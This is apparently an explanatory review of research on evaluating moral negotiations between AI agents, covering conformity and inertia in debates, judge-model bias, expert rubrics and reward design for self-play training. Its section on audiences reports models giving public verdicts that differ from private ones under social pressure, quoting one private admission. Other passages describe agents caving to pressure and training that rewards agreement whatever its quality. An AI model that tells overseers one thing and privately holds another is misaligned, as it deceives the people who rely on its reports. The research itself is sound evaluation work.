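Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model to separate *inertia*, a language model's tendency to repeat its own last verdict, from *conformity*, its tendency to choose verdicts that other agents have already given. The statistical model predicts each verdict from how often the language model gives it in general, how well the verdict fits the dilemma, whether the language model gave it in the previous round, and how many times other agents have given it.

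The estimates are odds ratios. Suppose GPT-4.1 would otherwise have a 20% chance of blaming both parties, or odds of 1 to 4. If it blamed both parties in the previous round, the odds are 8.31 times as high, and the probability rises to about 68%. If another model has just blamed both parties in the same round, the odds are instead 9.20 times as high, and the probability rises to about 70%. For Gemini, the two ratios are 2.76 and 5.21. For Claude, they are 4.39 and 1.03, so Claude was influenced by its own verdict in the previous round but almost unaffected by an earlier speaker in the same round.

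GPT-4.1 was thus the most stubborn of the three models when it had already committed to a verdict, and the most conformist when it had not. Results from a single protocol cannot show whether a model is "firm" or "agreeable" in general.

The prompts also affected how often the models changed their verdicts. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen told the models that consensus was as important as correctness, all of them changed their verdicts more often, but GPT-4.1 still changed them less often than the others. When instructed to concentrate on convincing their opponent, the models changed their verdicts less often and failed to agree more often.

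DeepSeek-V3.2 had about as much inertia as GPT-4.1, but its odds of choosing a verdict roughly halved if another model had just chosen it. Llama 3.1 8B changed its verdict more often than any other model, in up to 45% of dilemmas, but it also failed to reach agreement most often, so its changes were evidently not all concessions.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen also checked whether models that agreed on a verdict gave similar reasons. Another model labelled each explanation with up to five values from a list of 48, such as personal autonomy or empathy. The overlap between two explanations is the number of values they share divided by the number of distinct values across both. Two lists of five with three values in common score 3/7, or 0.43. In disputes that ended in agreement, the average overlap rose from 0.27–0.35 in the first round to 0.42–0.45 in the last. In disputes that ended without agreement,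 it rose only slightly.

This might mean that the models came to see the disputes in the same way, or that a model adopted its opponent's verdict and, since it still had to write a justification, took one from its opponent's last message. The automatic labels are also rough. One of the researchers labelled 100 explanations by hand, and the overlap between the two sets of labels averaged only 0.53.

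All three main models date from 2025 and answered without a separate reasoning step, and each debate ran only once. The exact rates may be a poor guide to current models.

### What changes when agents say they agree?

In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) studied newer models and measured agreement in five ways, or layers. Committees of two or three models discussed 50 survey questions on political and social issues. Some committees were copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, some mixed three GPT-5.6 models, and others combined Terra with Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling, two models with downloadable weights. For each turn, Qian told the speaker to look for common ground (friendly), told it to test the other position hard (hostile), or gave no instruction about tone (neutral).

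| Layer | What Qian measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | How far the speaker says it agrees with the message it is answering | Strong agreement in 70.7–96.3% of friendly replies and 9.5–19.3% of hostile ones |
| B | How much agreement a judge model finds in the reply | Same as the speaker's own label in 81.8–92.2% of replies |
| C | Whether the speaker changes its answer to the survey question | Changed in 4.1–5.2% of turns |
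| D | How strongly the speaker still supports its answer and its earlier reasoning | Answer almost certain; support for the reasoning fell in one of two models |
| E | Whether the speaker's last answer differs from its first | Unchanged in 92.2–96.6% of comparisons |

Agents may keep their answers throughout a debate, whether the transcript is full of warm agreement or objections. In one debate, Inkling and Terra both completely disagreed that university matters more for boys than for girls. Terra challenged two of Inkling's reasons, including the claim that university is a fundamental right. Inkling accepted both corrections and rewrote its reasoning but kept its answer. An evaluator who recorded only the answers would miss the effect of Terra's arguments.

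When members did change their answers, they had usually just conceded a point. Members who strongly agreed with a message that expressed mild disagreement with them switched their answers every time in the two kinds of committee made up only of GPT-5.6 models, and 55% of the time in the mixed committees. These figures come from only 16 to 20 turns in each kind of committee.

Qian also tested whether the content of a reply mattered or whether the speaker would have softened anyway as the conversation went on. The test used Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling because their developers' software gives the probability of each possible answer. Each model read two versions of the same conversation, one ending with the other member's real reply and the other with a neutral procedural sentence repeated to about the same length. The model then rated its own earlier position from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely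 agree).

When both members were mildly disagreeing, Qwen3.8-27B's average rating was 6.74 after the filler and 5.81 after the real reply. Inkling's were 6.97 and 6.84. When the other member strongly agreed, the real reply and the filler produced almost the same ratings. A longer conversation alone therefore can't explain why Qwen3.8-27B's support fell. But the real reply contained both an objection and the reasons for it, so the test doesn't show which had the effect.

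In another experiment, Qian secretly told one member to oppose the message it was answering. The share of recipients who mildly disagreed in return rose from 25.7% to 76.0%, but the share who changed their answer rose only from 6.4% to 7.7%.

### Why did one study find so much more movement?

Two of Sachdeva and van Nuenen's three models changed their verdicts on 28% to 41% of dilemmas, while Qian's models changed their final answers in less than 8% of comparisons. Part of the difference is probably that Qian's models disagreed less to begin with, so they had less reason to change their answers. Sachdeva and van Nuenen picked posts that had divided people, and their models started out disagreeing on between a third and a half of them. Qian picked questions that were suitable for debate, but even without instructions about tone, the models strongly agreed with 65% to 92% of the messages they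 answered.

The protocols also differed. Sachdeva and van Nuenen's debates continued until the models agreed or four rounds had passed. Qian's debates ran for a fixed number of turns and did not require a joint answer. In the two-member debates, each model spoke only twice. Qian's models also reasoned before answering.

The results overlap more than the headline figures suggest. GPT-4.1's change rate in simultaneous debates, 0.6% to 3.1%, is lower than that of any of Qian's committees. A shortage of objections can't be the whole explanation, because Qian's models rarely changed position even when another member was told to oppose them. Neither study ran the same models through both protocols, so it is unclear how much each difference matters. Anyone who reports a change rate should at least say how many cases began with a disagreement.

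### Positions that agents never adopted

A stability score is also meaningful only if the agent held its assigned position in the first place. In *Can AI agents make law?* (Ricaud and Galushko, 2026), models from six families drafted constitutions for an imaginary community of AI agents. In each of 40 sessions, one model played all the characters, such as an idealist and a libertarian. Half the sessions included an adversary called the Hegemon.

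The Hegemon worked well as an adversary with some models and failed completely with others. Z-AI's Hegemon voted against 94% of the provisions, while Mistral's and Elephant Alpha's voted for every one. Ricaud and Galushko found that these two Hegemons' first proposals, written before any debate, were already as cooperative as everyone else's, so they had not given in to pressure from the other characters.

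Something similar may explain why the agent for confidentiality in Anantaprayoon and colleagues' dialogue opened, oddly, by suggesting anonymous reporting.

Even an agent that adopts its role may drift away from it. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with one model supporting a proposal and the other opposing it. After each turn, the models filled in a questionnaire about their stance. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to move towards the middle whichever side they were given. In some debates, GPT models that were supposed to oppose a proposal became more supportive of it. Grok 4.1 stayed strongly supportive throughout.

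Ko and Geiping also ran debates in which neither model was assigned a side. Grok 4.1 again settled on a supportive stance, while Claude Haiku ended up slightly opposed. So Grok may have held steady as a supporter only because the role matched the stance it already tended to take. Similarly, if agent A gradually gives up confidentiality, it may be returning to the view its underlying model would take without instructions, and B's arguments may have had little effect.

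### Does an audience make a difference?

Social psychologists distinguish two reasons for following a group: people may treat others' opinions as evidence about the right answer, or they may go along because of social pressure (*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, 2026). In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) tested whether models yield to social pressure, using a question that has no right answer. A model had to vote on whether a meeting room should display a banana or an apple. In the prompt, the researchers gave it a private preference for one fruit and told it that several other participants preferred the other.

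Four of the six models followed the others more often when the ballot was public and named than when it was anonymous. GPT-5.1 barely reacted to the named ballot, but it conformed much more when the prompt added that the vote would affect its later evaluation. The reasons for choosing either fruit were the same in every version, so the models conformed more because of the audience.

Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, compared public and private statements in longer conversations. Two agents discussed a promotion, endorsing a bill or submitting a research paper. At each turn, an agent gave a confidential answer that the other agent never saw, then a public one. In some versions, the first agent had a reason to please the second, such as an upcoming grant application.

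Averaged over ten models, the first agent's public and private verdicts differed in about 3% of turns without such a reason and in about 40% with one. When the extra background supported the first agent's own position, the verdicts differed in less than 1% of turns, so adding context did not cause the split. The rate under pressure varied greatly between models, with Gemini 3.1 Pro's two verdicts differing in more than 90% of turns and Claude Opus 4.6's in about 9%. One agent explained privately that it had "publicly aligned with the committee to maintain momentum and honor my sponsor's influence".

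Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues treat the private answer only as a second output, which the model produces for a different audience, and not as what the agent really thinks. A prompt that describes a powerful sponsor and then offers confidentiality may suggest a familiar story in which a character admits to going along with the boss. Still, an evaluator has good reason to distrust a public agreement that an agent takes back as soon as the other side can't see its answer.

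Who applies the pressure also matters. *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (2026) found that no model gave in significantly when an audit client asked for a lower estimate. Some models moved towards more cautious estimates when challenged, mostly by people inside the audit firm. The models behaved alike where professional norms were explicit, but differed from one another where the norms left room for judgement. An agent representing the therapist might similarly refuse a plain request to break the rules, but behave less predictably when a supervisor raises a hard case that the rules don't settle.

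### Groups can move without an opponent

Models may also change their moral judgements when nobody is arguing for the other side. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) compared the ratings of single models with those of groups of two or three copies of a model. Each group discussed dilemmas for six rounds, working towards a shared judgement. Each copy rated how acceptable an action was from 1 to 7, and wrote a private reflection at the end.

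Groups found harm more acceptable than single models did in personal dilemmas, which involve directly harming someone, such as pushing one person to their death to save five. Their odds of giving a higher rating were about 1.8 times those of a single model. All six models showed the shift, although GPT-4.1 showed it only in groups of three. Ratings did not change significantly in impersonal dilemmas, such as flipping a switch to redirect a danger.

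Human groups shift in the same direction, and one study attributed this to greater attention to consequences. The explanation for the models is less clear. For five of the six models, groups were more willing than a single model to accept harming someone as a means to a good end. Keshmirian and colleagues also suggest that groups became more impartial between strangers and people close to them, but their results show no significant increase in impartiality for any individual model. The groups also had six rounds to reconsider, and single models apparently did not. A better comparison would give a single model six rounds alone.

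If the shift carries over to negotiations, two agents might be more willing to sacrifice the client for the prisoner's sake than either would be alone. Their transcript might show no sign of pressure, so an evaluator could detect the shift only by asking each agent for its judgement before they met.

### How to tell persuasion from pressure

An evaluator who wants to know why A moved from S to V should first check whether A ever adopted its role. Before the negotiation, the evaluator can ask A in private to rank the four options, and ask the same model to rank them without a role. Each request should be repeated, because a model may answer the same question differently the next time. If A puts reporting the client first, or if the two rankings are always the same, the instructions may have had no effect.

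Such changes can be common. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five copies of GPT-4o answer multiple-choice questions and examined the questions on which the copies disagreed. When they asked each copy to reconsider without seeing the others' answers, 37% of the answers changed. The rate was 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 74% for Qwen3-Plus. Of the answers GPT-4o kept after reconsidering, 29% changed to another copy's answer when the model saw the others' answers without their reasons.

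The evaluator can combine Qian's filler test with Hao and colleagues' comparison by stopping the negotiation just before A changes its position, varying what A reads next, and asking A to rank the options again. Suppose the evaluator does this 100 times for each version of the text and counts how often A ranks V first. The table gives invented results for two agents.

| What A reads next | An agent that responds to reasons | An agent that responds to pressure |
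|---|---|---|
| Only a request to reconsider | 8 | 8 |
| Filler as long as B's message | 9 | 9 |
| B's demand for V, without reasons | 12 | 45 |
| B's demand for V, with reasons | 50 | 48 |

The evaluator needs the bare demand to tell the two agents apart, because they would look almost the same if it ran only the filler and the full message. The demand alone gives A no evidence that V is right, since B demands V because its instructions tell it to pursue justice for the prisoner. An independent expert's disagreement, by contrast, can be a reason to reconsider even if the expert doesn't explain it.

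The evaluator should also reverse the speaking order. In Ricaud and Galushko's sessions, one character supplied 36% of the clauses with an identifiable source, while most of the others supplied around 15% each. That character spoke first in every session because its file name came first alphabetically. If A and B settle on V whenever A opens and on N (notifying the authorities through a lawyer) whenever B opens, the speaking order has determined the outcome. Averaging over both orders would hide this, so the evaluator should report the results for each order separately.

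After the negotiation, the evaluator can ask A for another private ranking. If A accepted V but still ranks silence first, it has compromised. If it now ranks V first, it has apparently changed its mind. If it told B that V was right but ranks silence first in private, it was probably being accommodating in public. These interpretations are more convincing if A gives the same ranking several times and does not expect B or a moderator to see it.

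### What the tests leave open

Even if A moved because of B's reasons, its new position may be worse than its old one. Nobody can count how often this happens in moral disputes, but Hao and colleagues could count it in their study because their questions had known answers. They found 487 answers that the model kept after reconsidering and after seeing other answers, but changed to another copy's answer after reading the others' reasoning. Of these, 146 went from wrong to right, 166 went from right to wrong, and 175 were wrong both before and after.

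Suppose the tests show that A moved to V because B pointed out that the prisoner's last chance to appeal was a month away. The deadline is clearly relevant, but A and B already disagreed about whether it outweighs a promise to keep the client's secret, and no comparison with filler can settle that question.

How open an agent should be to persuasion also depends on its job. A lawyer who comes to think the other side is right should still argue the client's case, but a member of an ethics committee should be willing to change their mind. An instruction to honour confidentiality doesn't specify which of these roles A has. The designers or the principal need to decide this before the talks begin, because afterwards it is easy to justify whatever the agent did as either open-mindedness or integrity.

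## Can an AI judge or an expert rubric score a moral compromise?

Two agents can agree for good reasons and still produce a poor plan, so evaluators need to assess the plan itself. Few can pay ethicists to read thousands of agreements, so many use a *judge model*, a language model that evaluates other models' outputs. The judge may pick the better of two answers or score each one against a *rubric*, a written list of criteria.

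### Win rates and rubric scores

In pairwise judging, the judge reads a dilemma, two answers and an instruction, such as "Choose the answer that resolves the conflict better." The order of the answers can change the result, as *Who Judges Matters* (2026) notes in reviewing earlier work, so the evaluator presents each pair twice, once in each order. An answer wins only if the judge prefers it both times. If the judge picks the first-listed answer both times, the evaluator learns nothing about the answers and usually discards the pair.

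The *win rate* is the share of the remaining pairs that a model wins. Suppose a judge compares two models' plans for 100 dilemmas, and the first model wins 45, the second wins 30, and the other 25 are discarded because the judge gives contradictory verdicts. The first model's win rate is 45/75, or 60%, although it won fewer than half of the comparisons. Six wins, four losses and 90 discarded pairs would also give 60%, so an evaluator should report the number of discarded pairs. A win rate also measures only relative quality, so the better of two plans may still be bad.

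In rubric scoring, a judge scores one answer at a time. Some rubrics describe what deserves each score, and the judge gives the whole answer a single number. Others are checklists, where the judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion and the evaluator adds up the points.

### Training a model to negotiate

Anantaprayoon and colleagues, whose paper includes the therapist's dilemma, used judges both to train a model and to evaluate it. They had Gemini 3 Pro write 1,100 dilemmas and 25 pairs of opposed personas. About 30% of the dilemmas were high-stakes professional cases, 40% concerned relationships, and 30% were everyday matters, such as what to do about a coworker who takes credit for shared ideas. Some of the persona pairs conflict over working style more than over morals. In the pair that agreed least often, one agent wanted a perfectly orderly plan and the other wanted some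 chaos in it. They reached agreement in 82.5% of their negotiations.

In each negotiation, a Qwen3-14B model talked to a frozen copy of itself (*self-play*). Each had one of the two personas and saw only the last two turns of the conversation. They had seven turns to agree on a concrete plan, and GPT-4o-mini judged after every turn whether they had. The model in training then wrote up the result, and GPT-4o-mini gave this text a reward from 0 to 5. If the agents had not agreed, the reward was 0.

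The reward measures *Collective Agency*, an ideal from the team's earlier work that combines knowledge, benevolence, power (the capacity to carry out one's intentions) and vitality (the capacity to renew oneself and grow). An answer gets 5 if it explicitly brings all four together and weakens none. The rubric includes the instruction to "reward synthesis, not balance-by-compromise". This standard is awkward for the therapist's dilemma, because every option has a downside for somebody. An answer may well score lower if it mentions that voluntary disclosure (V) puts pressure on the client than if it presents a plan as having no downside. The trained model's answer presents its plan this way, as compromising neither professional ethics nor justice.

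According to the paper, the judge reads the full dialogue, but the printed prompt contains only the dilemma, the personas and the final text. A judge given only that prompt couldn't tell whether agent A had been persuaded or had given in.

For each dilemma, the training method produced eight dialogues and compared their rewards. It made the agent's turns in the above-average dialogues more likely and those in the below-average ones less likely. It did not train on the write-up, so that the model would learn to negotiate better rather than summarise better. On dilemmas reserved for evaluation, the agreement rate rose from about 91% to 97% during training, and the average number of rounds fell from 2.3 to 1.9. The average reward rose from about 3.6 to 4.7, mainly because the worst results improved.

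### Two criteria, opposite rankings

Anantaprayoon and colleagues then compared three models on 100 new dilemmas: the base model, the model trained by negotiation, and a *single-agent* model. They had trained the single-agent model for Collective Agency on ordinary requests, such as planning a family holiday, without negotiation. GPT-5.2 compared the answers twice, once for Collective Agency and once for conflict resolution. The table gives the first-named model's win rate under greedy decoding, where each model always outputs its most probable next word.

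| Comparison | Collective Agency | Conflict resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Single-agent model against base model | 62.6% | 39.8% |
| Negotiation-trained model against base model | 59.4% | 57.1% |
| Negotiation-trained model against single-agent model | 49.1% | 67.7% |

The single-agent model beat the base model on the first criterion and lost to it on the second. These figures varied by 4 to 10 points between runs, but the reversal also appeared when word selection included some randomness (win rates of 58.0% and 41.8%). More runs would make the win rates more precise, but to choose between the rankings, someone has to decide whether a good resolution expands everyone's agency or deals directly with the conflict.

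The single-agent model also reached agreement faster than the base model, in an average of 1.73 rounds instead of 2.13, but GPT-5.2 judged its resolutions to be worse. This fits Anantaprayoon and colleagues' warning that quick convergence may be premature compromise. They did not ask people to evaluate any of the answers, so both columns of the table show only GPT-5.2's judgments.

The judge's explanations are a reason for some caution. In the therapist's dilemma, the judge chose the negotiation-trained model's plan for voluntary disclosure over the base model's plan for anonymous disclosure. It reasonably objected that an anonymous confession may be of little use in court. But it also faulted the base model for promising to ensure the prisoner is exonerated and for leaving too much to the client. The winning answer makes the same promise in almost the same words and also depends entirely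 on the client's willingness to confess.

### When the score becomes the target

Once a developer trains a model to raise a judge's score, the score is weaker evidence of quality. Training reinforces whatever the judge rewards, including things it rewards by mistake. The single-agent model may be an example, since it did better on the ideal it was trained for but got worse at resolving conflicts.

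Because failed negotiations get a reward of 0, training pushes the model away from deadlock just as strongly when all the available deals are bad as when they are good. The training method takes each dialogue's reward, subtracts the average of its group of eight, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose seven dialogues end in agreements that score 4 and the eighth ends without one. The average is 3.5 and the standard deviation about 1.32, so each agreement gets +0.38 and the failure gets −2.65. If the seven agreements instead score only 1, the mark for plans that reduce people's agency, the average falls to 0.875 and the standard deviation to about 0.33, but the results are still +0.38 and −2.65.

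A refusal also never earns more than an agreement, because even the worst agreement gets at least 0. If A proposed framing a second innocent person and B refused until time ran out, B would earn no more than if it had agreed. This reward would therefore produce the rise in agreement from 91% to 97% whether or not the model had become better at moral reasoning.

To check that the model had not just learned what GPT-4o-mini scores highly, Anantaprayoon and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rescore 100 of the agreements with the same rubric. The two judges gave the same score in 28% of cases, and the correlation between their scores was only 0.24. GPT-5.2 repeated its own score in 91% of cases when it scored the agreements a second time, so it was evidently applying the rubric consistently but differently from GPT-4o-mini.

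Anantaprayoon and colleagues reply that only the order of the scores matters in training, and that the two judges' orders match on average. GPT-5.2 gave average scores of 3.22, 3.42 and 3.58 to agreements that GPT-4o-mini had scored 3, 4 and 5. These differences are small, and they compare agreements on different dilemmas. Training depends on how a judge ranks eight dialogues about the same dilemma, which the check did not test.

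Using a training judge from another company might help. Cooper and Velásquez had one model repeatedly rewrite a prompt to make the answers name more stakeholders and uncertainties, as counted by a judge. In one run, Claude Haiku 4.5 both wrote and judged the answers. In the other, Grok 4.1 Fast was the judge. With the prompt from the first run, an Anthropic judge later counted 0.80 more stakeholders per answer in Haiku's outputs than an outside judge did. With the prompt from the second, the gap was 0.46. But the outside judge was Grok again, so the gap may have narrowed because the second prompt was tuned to how Grok counts.

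### Marking the reasoning instead of the verdict

Experts who disagree about what the therapist should do may still agree about what a careful answer has to consider. *MOREBENCH* (2025) relies on this idea. Fifty-three people with training in moral philosophy, most of them with doctorates, wrote criteria for its 1,000 scenarios. Each scenario has at least 20 criteria, for a total of 23,018, and a second expert reviewed every list. The criteria cover whether an answer identifies the relevant considerations, reasons clearly, weighs them against each other, helps the person decide and avoids harmful advice. Experts also weighted each criterion from −3 for a critical fault to +3 for a critical merit.

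An answer's score is the total weight of the merits it has and the faults it avoids, as a share of the total weight of all the items, ignoring minus signs. (The printed formula would also reward faults, but the accompanying text describes the rule given here.) Suppose a rubric for the therapist's dilemma has weights of 3 for recognising the injustice to the prisoner, 2 for acknowledging the duty of confidentiality, 3 for saying what to do if the client refuses and −2 for advising the therapist to deceive the client. The answer from Anantaprayoon and colleagues' trained model would earn 7 of 10 points, losing 3 because it doesn't say what to do if the client refuses. An answer that recommended reporting the client could earn all 10.

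The designers tested whether the rubrics are neutral between verdicts. For 30 scenarios, one group of experts wrote strong arguments for a randomly assigned conclusion, and another group did the same for the opposite conclusion. The two groups' average scores were 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But this test could hardly have detected bias in individual rubrics. Even if every rubric favoured one side of its dilemma, the random assignment would have given each group the favoured side about equally often, so the averages would still have been close. The gap between the two arguments' scores within each scenario would be more informative.

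On average, models from 2025 met 81% of the criteria for avoiding harmful advice but only 48% of those for weighing considerations against each other, according to the paper's table. The paper's text gives lower averages. The scores are for the models' written-out thinking rather than their final answers. In several model families, the smallest model scored highest, possibly because it wrote more and so had more chances to meet a criterion. Claude models lost points for often recommending a "nuanced compromise" without concrete steps, which would also be a serious fault in a plan for the therapist.

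### Are the experts' criteria too demanding?

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that these results understate what models can do. A good answer can omit some of the criteria in an expert's rubric, so Zhu and Lazar asked models to write rubrics themselves, as the experts had. On 100 scenarios, rubrics by Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro captured 84% to 89% of the experts' criteria by weight. The same models' ordinary answers scored only 68% to 72% against those criteria. Even the experts' own strong arguments left a good part of the rubrics unmet, which supports the claim that a good answer can omit some criteria.

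The models' lists also contained considerations that the experts had left out. Across 100 scenarios and 11 models, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 items that appeared only on a model's list and 2,542 that appeared only on an expert's, a ratio of 2.26. However, 2,559 of the models' extra items concerned practical wisdom or framing, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that someone might not count these as moral considerations, and excluding this category from both the models' and the experts' items lowers the ratio to about 1.6. The experts more often listed concrete effects on people's careers, reputations and institutions.

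Their other objection is that many of the experts' criteria break the benchmark's own rules. Some combine two requirements, so an answer that meets only one fails. Others are too specific to one line of argument. GPT-5.4 rewrote the criteria it classified as too specific, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. The rewriting changed 44% of the criteria and raised the average score of 13 models from 70.9 to 89.3.

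The rewritten criteria may be fairer, but they are also easier to meet. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0 on them, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2. Zhu and Lazar suggest that even small models have most of the moral knowledge these cases require. It is equally possible that the new criteria no longer separate good answers from mediocre ones. For example, in the therapist's dilemma, "says what to do if the client refuses" might become "considers the risks of the plan", which an answer could meet with a vague sentence about risk.

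Zhu and Lazar also distinguish listing considerations from organising them into a sound argument, and they think rubrics of this kind can't fully test the second ability. An evaluator of compromises especially needs to assess that ability, because A and B can both list confidentiality and the prisoner's freedom but disagree about how to weigh them.

### Scoring the compromise itself

A rubric can also describe what makes a compromise good. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, collected dilemmas with two options and had people and models write a compromise for each. The human writers were graduate students or had graduate degrees. They had 30 minutes of training, could not use AI, and were expected to cover at least 15 dilemmas in about two hours. They therefore had roughly eight minutes per dilemma to write both the compromise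 and a second alternative that reframed the problem.

Two raters from the same pool of writers then scored 100 compromises with a checklist, giving 1 for "yes", 0.5 for "a bit" and 0 for "no". The table shows the average scores out of 100.

| Criterion | People | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen 3.5 122B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible within the scenario's limits | 80.0 | 85.3 | 86.5 | 81.8 |
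| Others could realistically cooperate | 75.5 | 78.3 | 81.3 | 79.8 |
| Preserves the core values of both options | 73.8 | 95.5 | 91.0 | 84.5 |
| Gives both sides substantial weight | 57.3 | 79.8 | 73.0 | 60.8 |
| Handles the trade-off without new ethical problems | 57.8 | 88.5 | 74.0 | 69.0 |

In a separate test, 61 crowd workers with university degrees compared the compromises in pairs. Overall, the human compromises won 29% of their comparisons, and each model's won 57% or 58%. GPT-5 did best when the workers judged balance, winning 65%, but the other two models were ahead of it on feasibility. Philosophy specialists scored some of the compromises against duty-based, utilitarian and virtue-ethical checklists, and they also rated the models' work above the people's. The evidence that models can write attractive compromises is therefore fairly strong, though the human writers worked quickly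 and were not professional mediators. Nobody carried out any of the compromises, so the feasibility scores are only predictions.

Choi and colleagues' parity criterion, that a compromise should give substantial weight to both sides, suggests a balance of about 50:50 or 60:40. This is a moral assumption. An even split of stolen money between the thief and the owner would get full marks for parity, and a plan that returned most of it to the owner would lose points.

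Choi and colleagues also asked people and 15 models to choose among the two original options, a compromise and a reframed alternative. People chose one of the two new alternatives 60.4% of the time when a person had written them and 62.2% when GPT-5 had. For the models, the figures were 41.0% and 82.0%. Because the human-written and GPT-5-written alternatives belonged to different dilemmas, Choi and colleagues call the gap descriptive rather than causal. Still, people answered the same dilemmas as the models and showed almost no gap, so the models were apparently responding to something that mattered little to people.

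The wording of the question also mattered. GPT-4o chose a compromise or reframed alternative 41% of the time when asked only for the most ethical option, and 59% of the time when asked about resolving the conflict. An evaluator who uses the second wording gives compromise an advantage.

### The same verdict on different grounds

A judge that reaches the same verdicts as people may still have different reasons for them. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* compares the verdicts and reasons that people and seven models gave on 500 moral questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the human majority verdict on 88% to 89% of the questions. In one question, someone who is supposed to pay cash at a toll booth refuses because they stole the car. All three people who answered and all the models rejected this excuse, but two of the people called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while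 every model called it morally wrong.

For everyday moral questions, the study also measured how far two respondents' lists of principles overlapped, from 0 for no principles in common to 1 for identical lists. The average overlap was 0.420 between two people, 0.350 between a person and a model, and 0.687 between two of the three leading models. People's lists overlapped with the models' lists nearly as much as with each other's, but the leading models' lists were much more alike. The human sample was only five annotators from a broadly Central European background. Also, the principles a model lists may not be what produced its verdict.

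These differences can affect how a judge assesses a compromise. In questions about duties and excuses, people appealed most often to promise-keeping, which appeared much less in the models' answers. Suppose A and B agree to pass on an account of the confession that could never be traced to the client. A judge that focuses mainly on harm may find nothing wrong with this plan, even though the client may see it as a betrayal. An evaluator who checked only the judge's verdicts on past cases could miss this weakness until a case depended on a promise.

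### Do judges favour their relatives?

Judges may also favour answers from their own model or from other models by the same developer. But a judge may pick its own model's answers because they are better, so researchers need to separate favouritism from quality. One method is to compare the judge's choices with other judges' choices on the same answers. If a Claude judge picks Claude's compromises 60% of the time and other companies' models pick them 55% of the time, the estimated favouritism is 5 percentage points.

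*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that every judge it tested on medical questions ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding which model had written each answer removed only about 8% of the effect, so the judges seem to favor the kind of answer they write themselves rather than the name attached to it. Removing the rubric did not weaken the effect, so the rubric was not the cause.

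The evidence that AI judges favour related models is weaker. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and LLaMA judges favoured smaller models from their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 points, while a Qwen judge was 2.8 points harder on its own family. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong pattern of favouritism. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no significant favouritism in any of three families after adjusting for human ratings. None of these studies tested moral compromises, and the size of the bias probably depends on the task and the models.

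Favouritism of this kind can't explain why the two criteria in Anantaprayoon and colleagues' study produced opposite rankings, because an OpenAI model was judging three versions of Qwen3-14B. Zhu and Lazar's judge, GPT-OSS-120B, also scored its own answers. It gave itself 70.2 on the original criteria, slightly below the other models' average of 70.9.

### What it means when judges agree

These tests compare each judge with other judges, so they would find no favouritism if all the judges liked the same features of machine-written text. Choi and colleagues' results suggest that judges may share such a preference. GPT-5 chose the new alternatives 45 points more often when GPT-5 had written them, but the gap also averaged about 40 points for the 12 models from other companies, so a panel of judges from different developers would not have removed it.

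Judges may therefore agree because they were trained similarly, just as Kohli's nine models often made the same mistakes. Disagreement is easier to interpret. When GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 score the same agreement differently under the same rubric, either the rubric is too vague to determine a score or at least one model is applying it in a way its designers did not intend.

Human checks can show which of these is the problem if the criteria are narrow enough. For *MOREBENCH*, two experts independently decided whether answers met particular criteria, and they agreed well (a kappa of 0.75, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). *MOREBENCH* then measured the judge's accuracy against the experts' decisions. The judge's F1 score, which penalises both missed criteria and false alarms, was at least 76 out of 100 for every model and type of scenario checked. People who disagree about confidentiality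 can usually agree on whether a plan specifies what happens if the client refuses. They are much less likely to agree on whether it achieves a "synthesis" of confidentiality and justice, so there would be no reliable human answer to check the judge against.

An evaluator could test for a taste that all judge models share by having a person and a model each write a compromise for the same dilemma, then having people and judge models compare the two without knowing who wrote them. For the therapist's dilemma, both texts could describe the same plan, including the deadline and the provision for a refusal. If the judge models consistently preferred the model's version and people did not, the judge models would be reacting to the writing rather than to the plan.

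## Which checks work without deciding who is morally right?

An evaluator can test a plan for some faults without taking a side. People who disagree about whether to report the therapist's client will also disagree about which plan deserves the higher score, but they would probably agree that a plan shouldn't depend on which agent spoke first or on a false claim about the law.

### Changes that should make no difference

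An *invariance test* changes something that should not matter and checks whether the outcome stays the same. In the therapist's dilemma, the evaluator can let agent B go first instead of agent A, reword the case without changing the facts, give the client a different name, or swap which copy of the model argues for confidentiality. If the agents choose voluntary disclosure (V) in one version and a notice through a lawyer (N) in another, what happens to the client depends on a detail that nobody would offer as a reason for either choice.

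These tests don't need a judge model. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) warns of an "acute bootstrapping problem" in using one language model to assess another's moral competence, presumably because the judge would need the ability it is supposed to measure. The alternative is to give a model two versions of a case and mechanically compare the moral features it identifies in each.

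Suppose a model answers "yes" both when asked whether it approves of V and when asked whether it opposes V. It may have no settled view, or it may favour the word "yes" or whichever answer is printed first. A single reversed question can't separate these explanations. Huang (2026) separates them by asking the question in every combination of direction, printed order and answer label.

Some changes to how a dispute is presented affect a model's verdict much more than others. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) altered 2,939 everyday disputes from the Reddit community they had used for their debates. Verdicts that stayed the same after small changes of wording still flipped when the researchers told the story from another point of view or asked for the verdict in a different way. Only 35.7% of verdicts were the same under all three ways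 of asking.

### Checks on the deal itself

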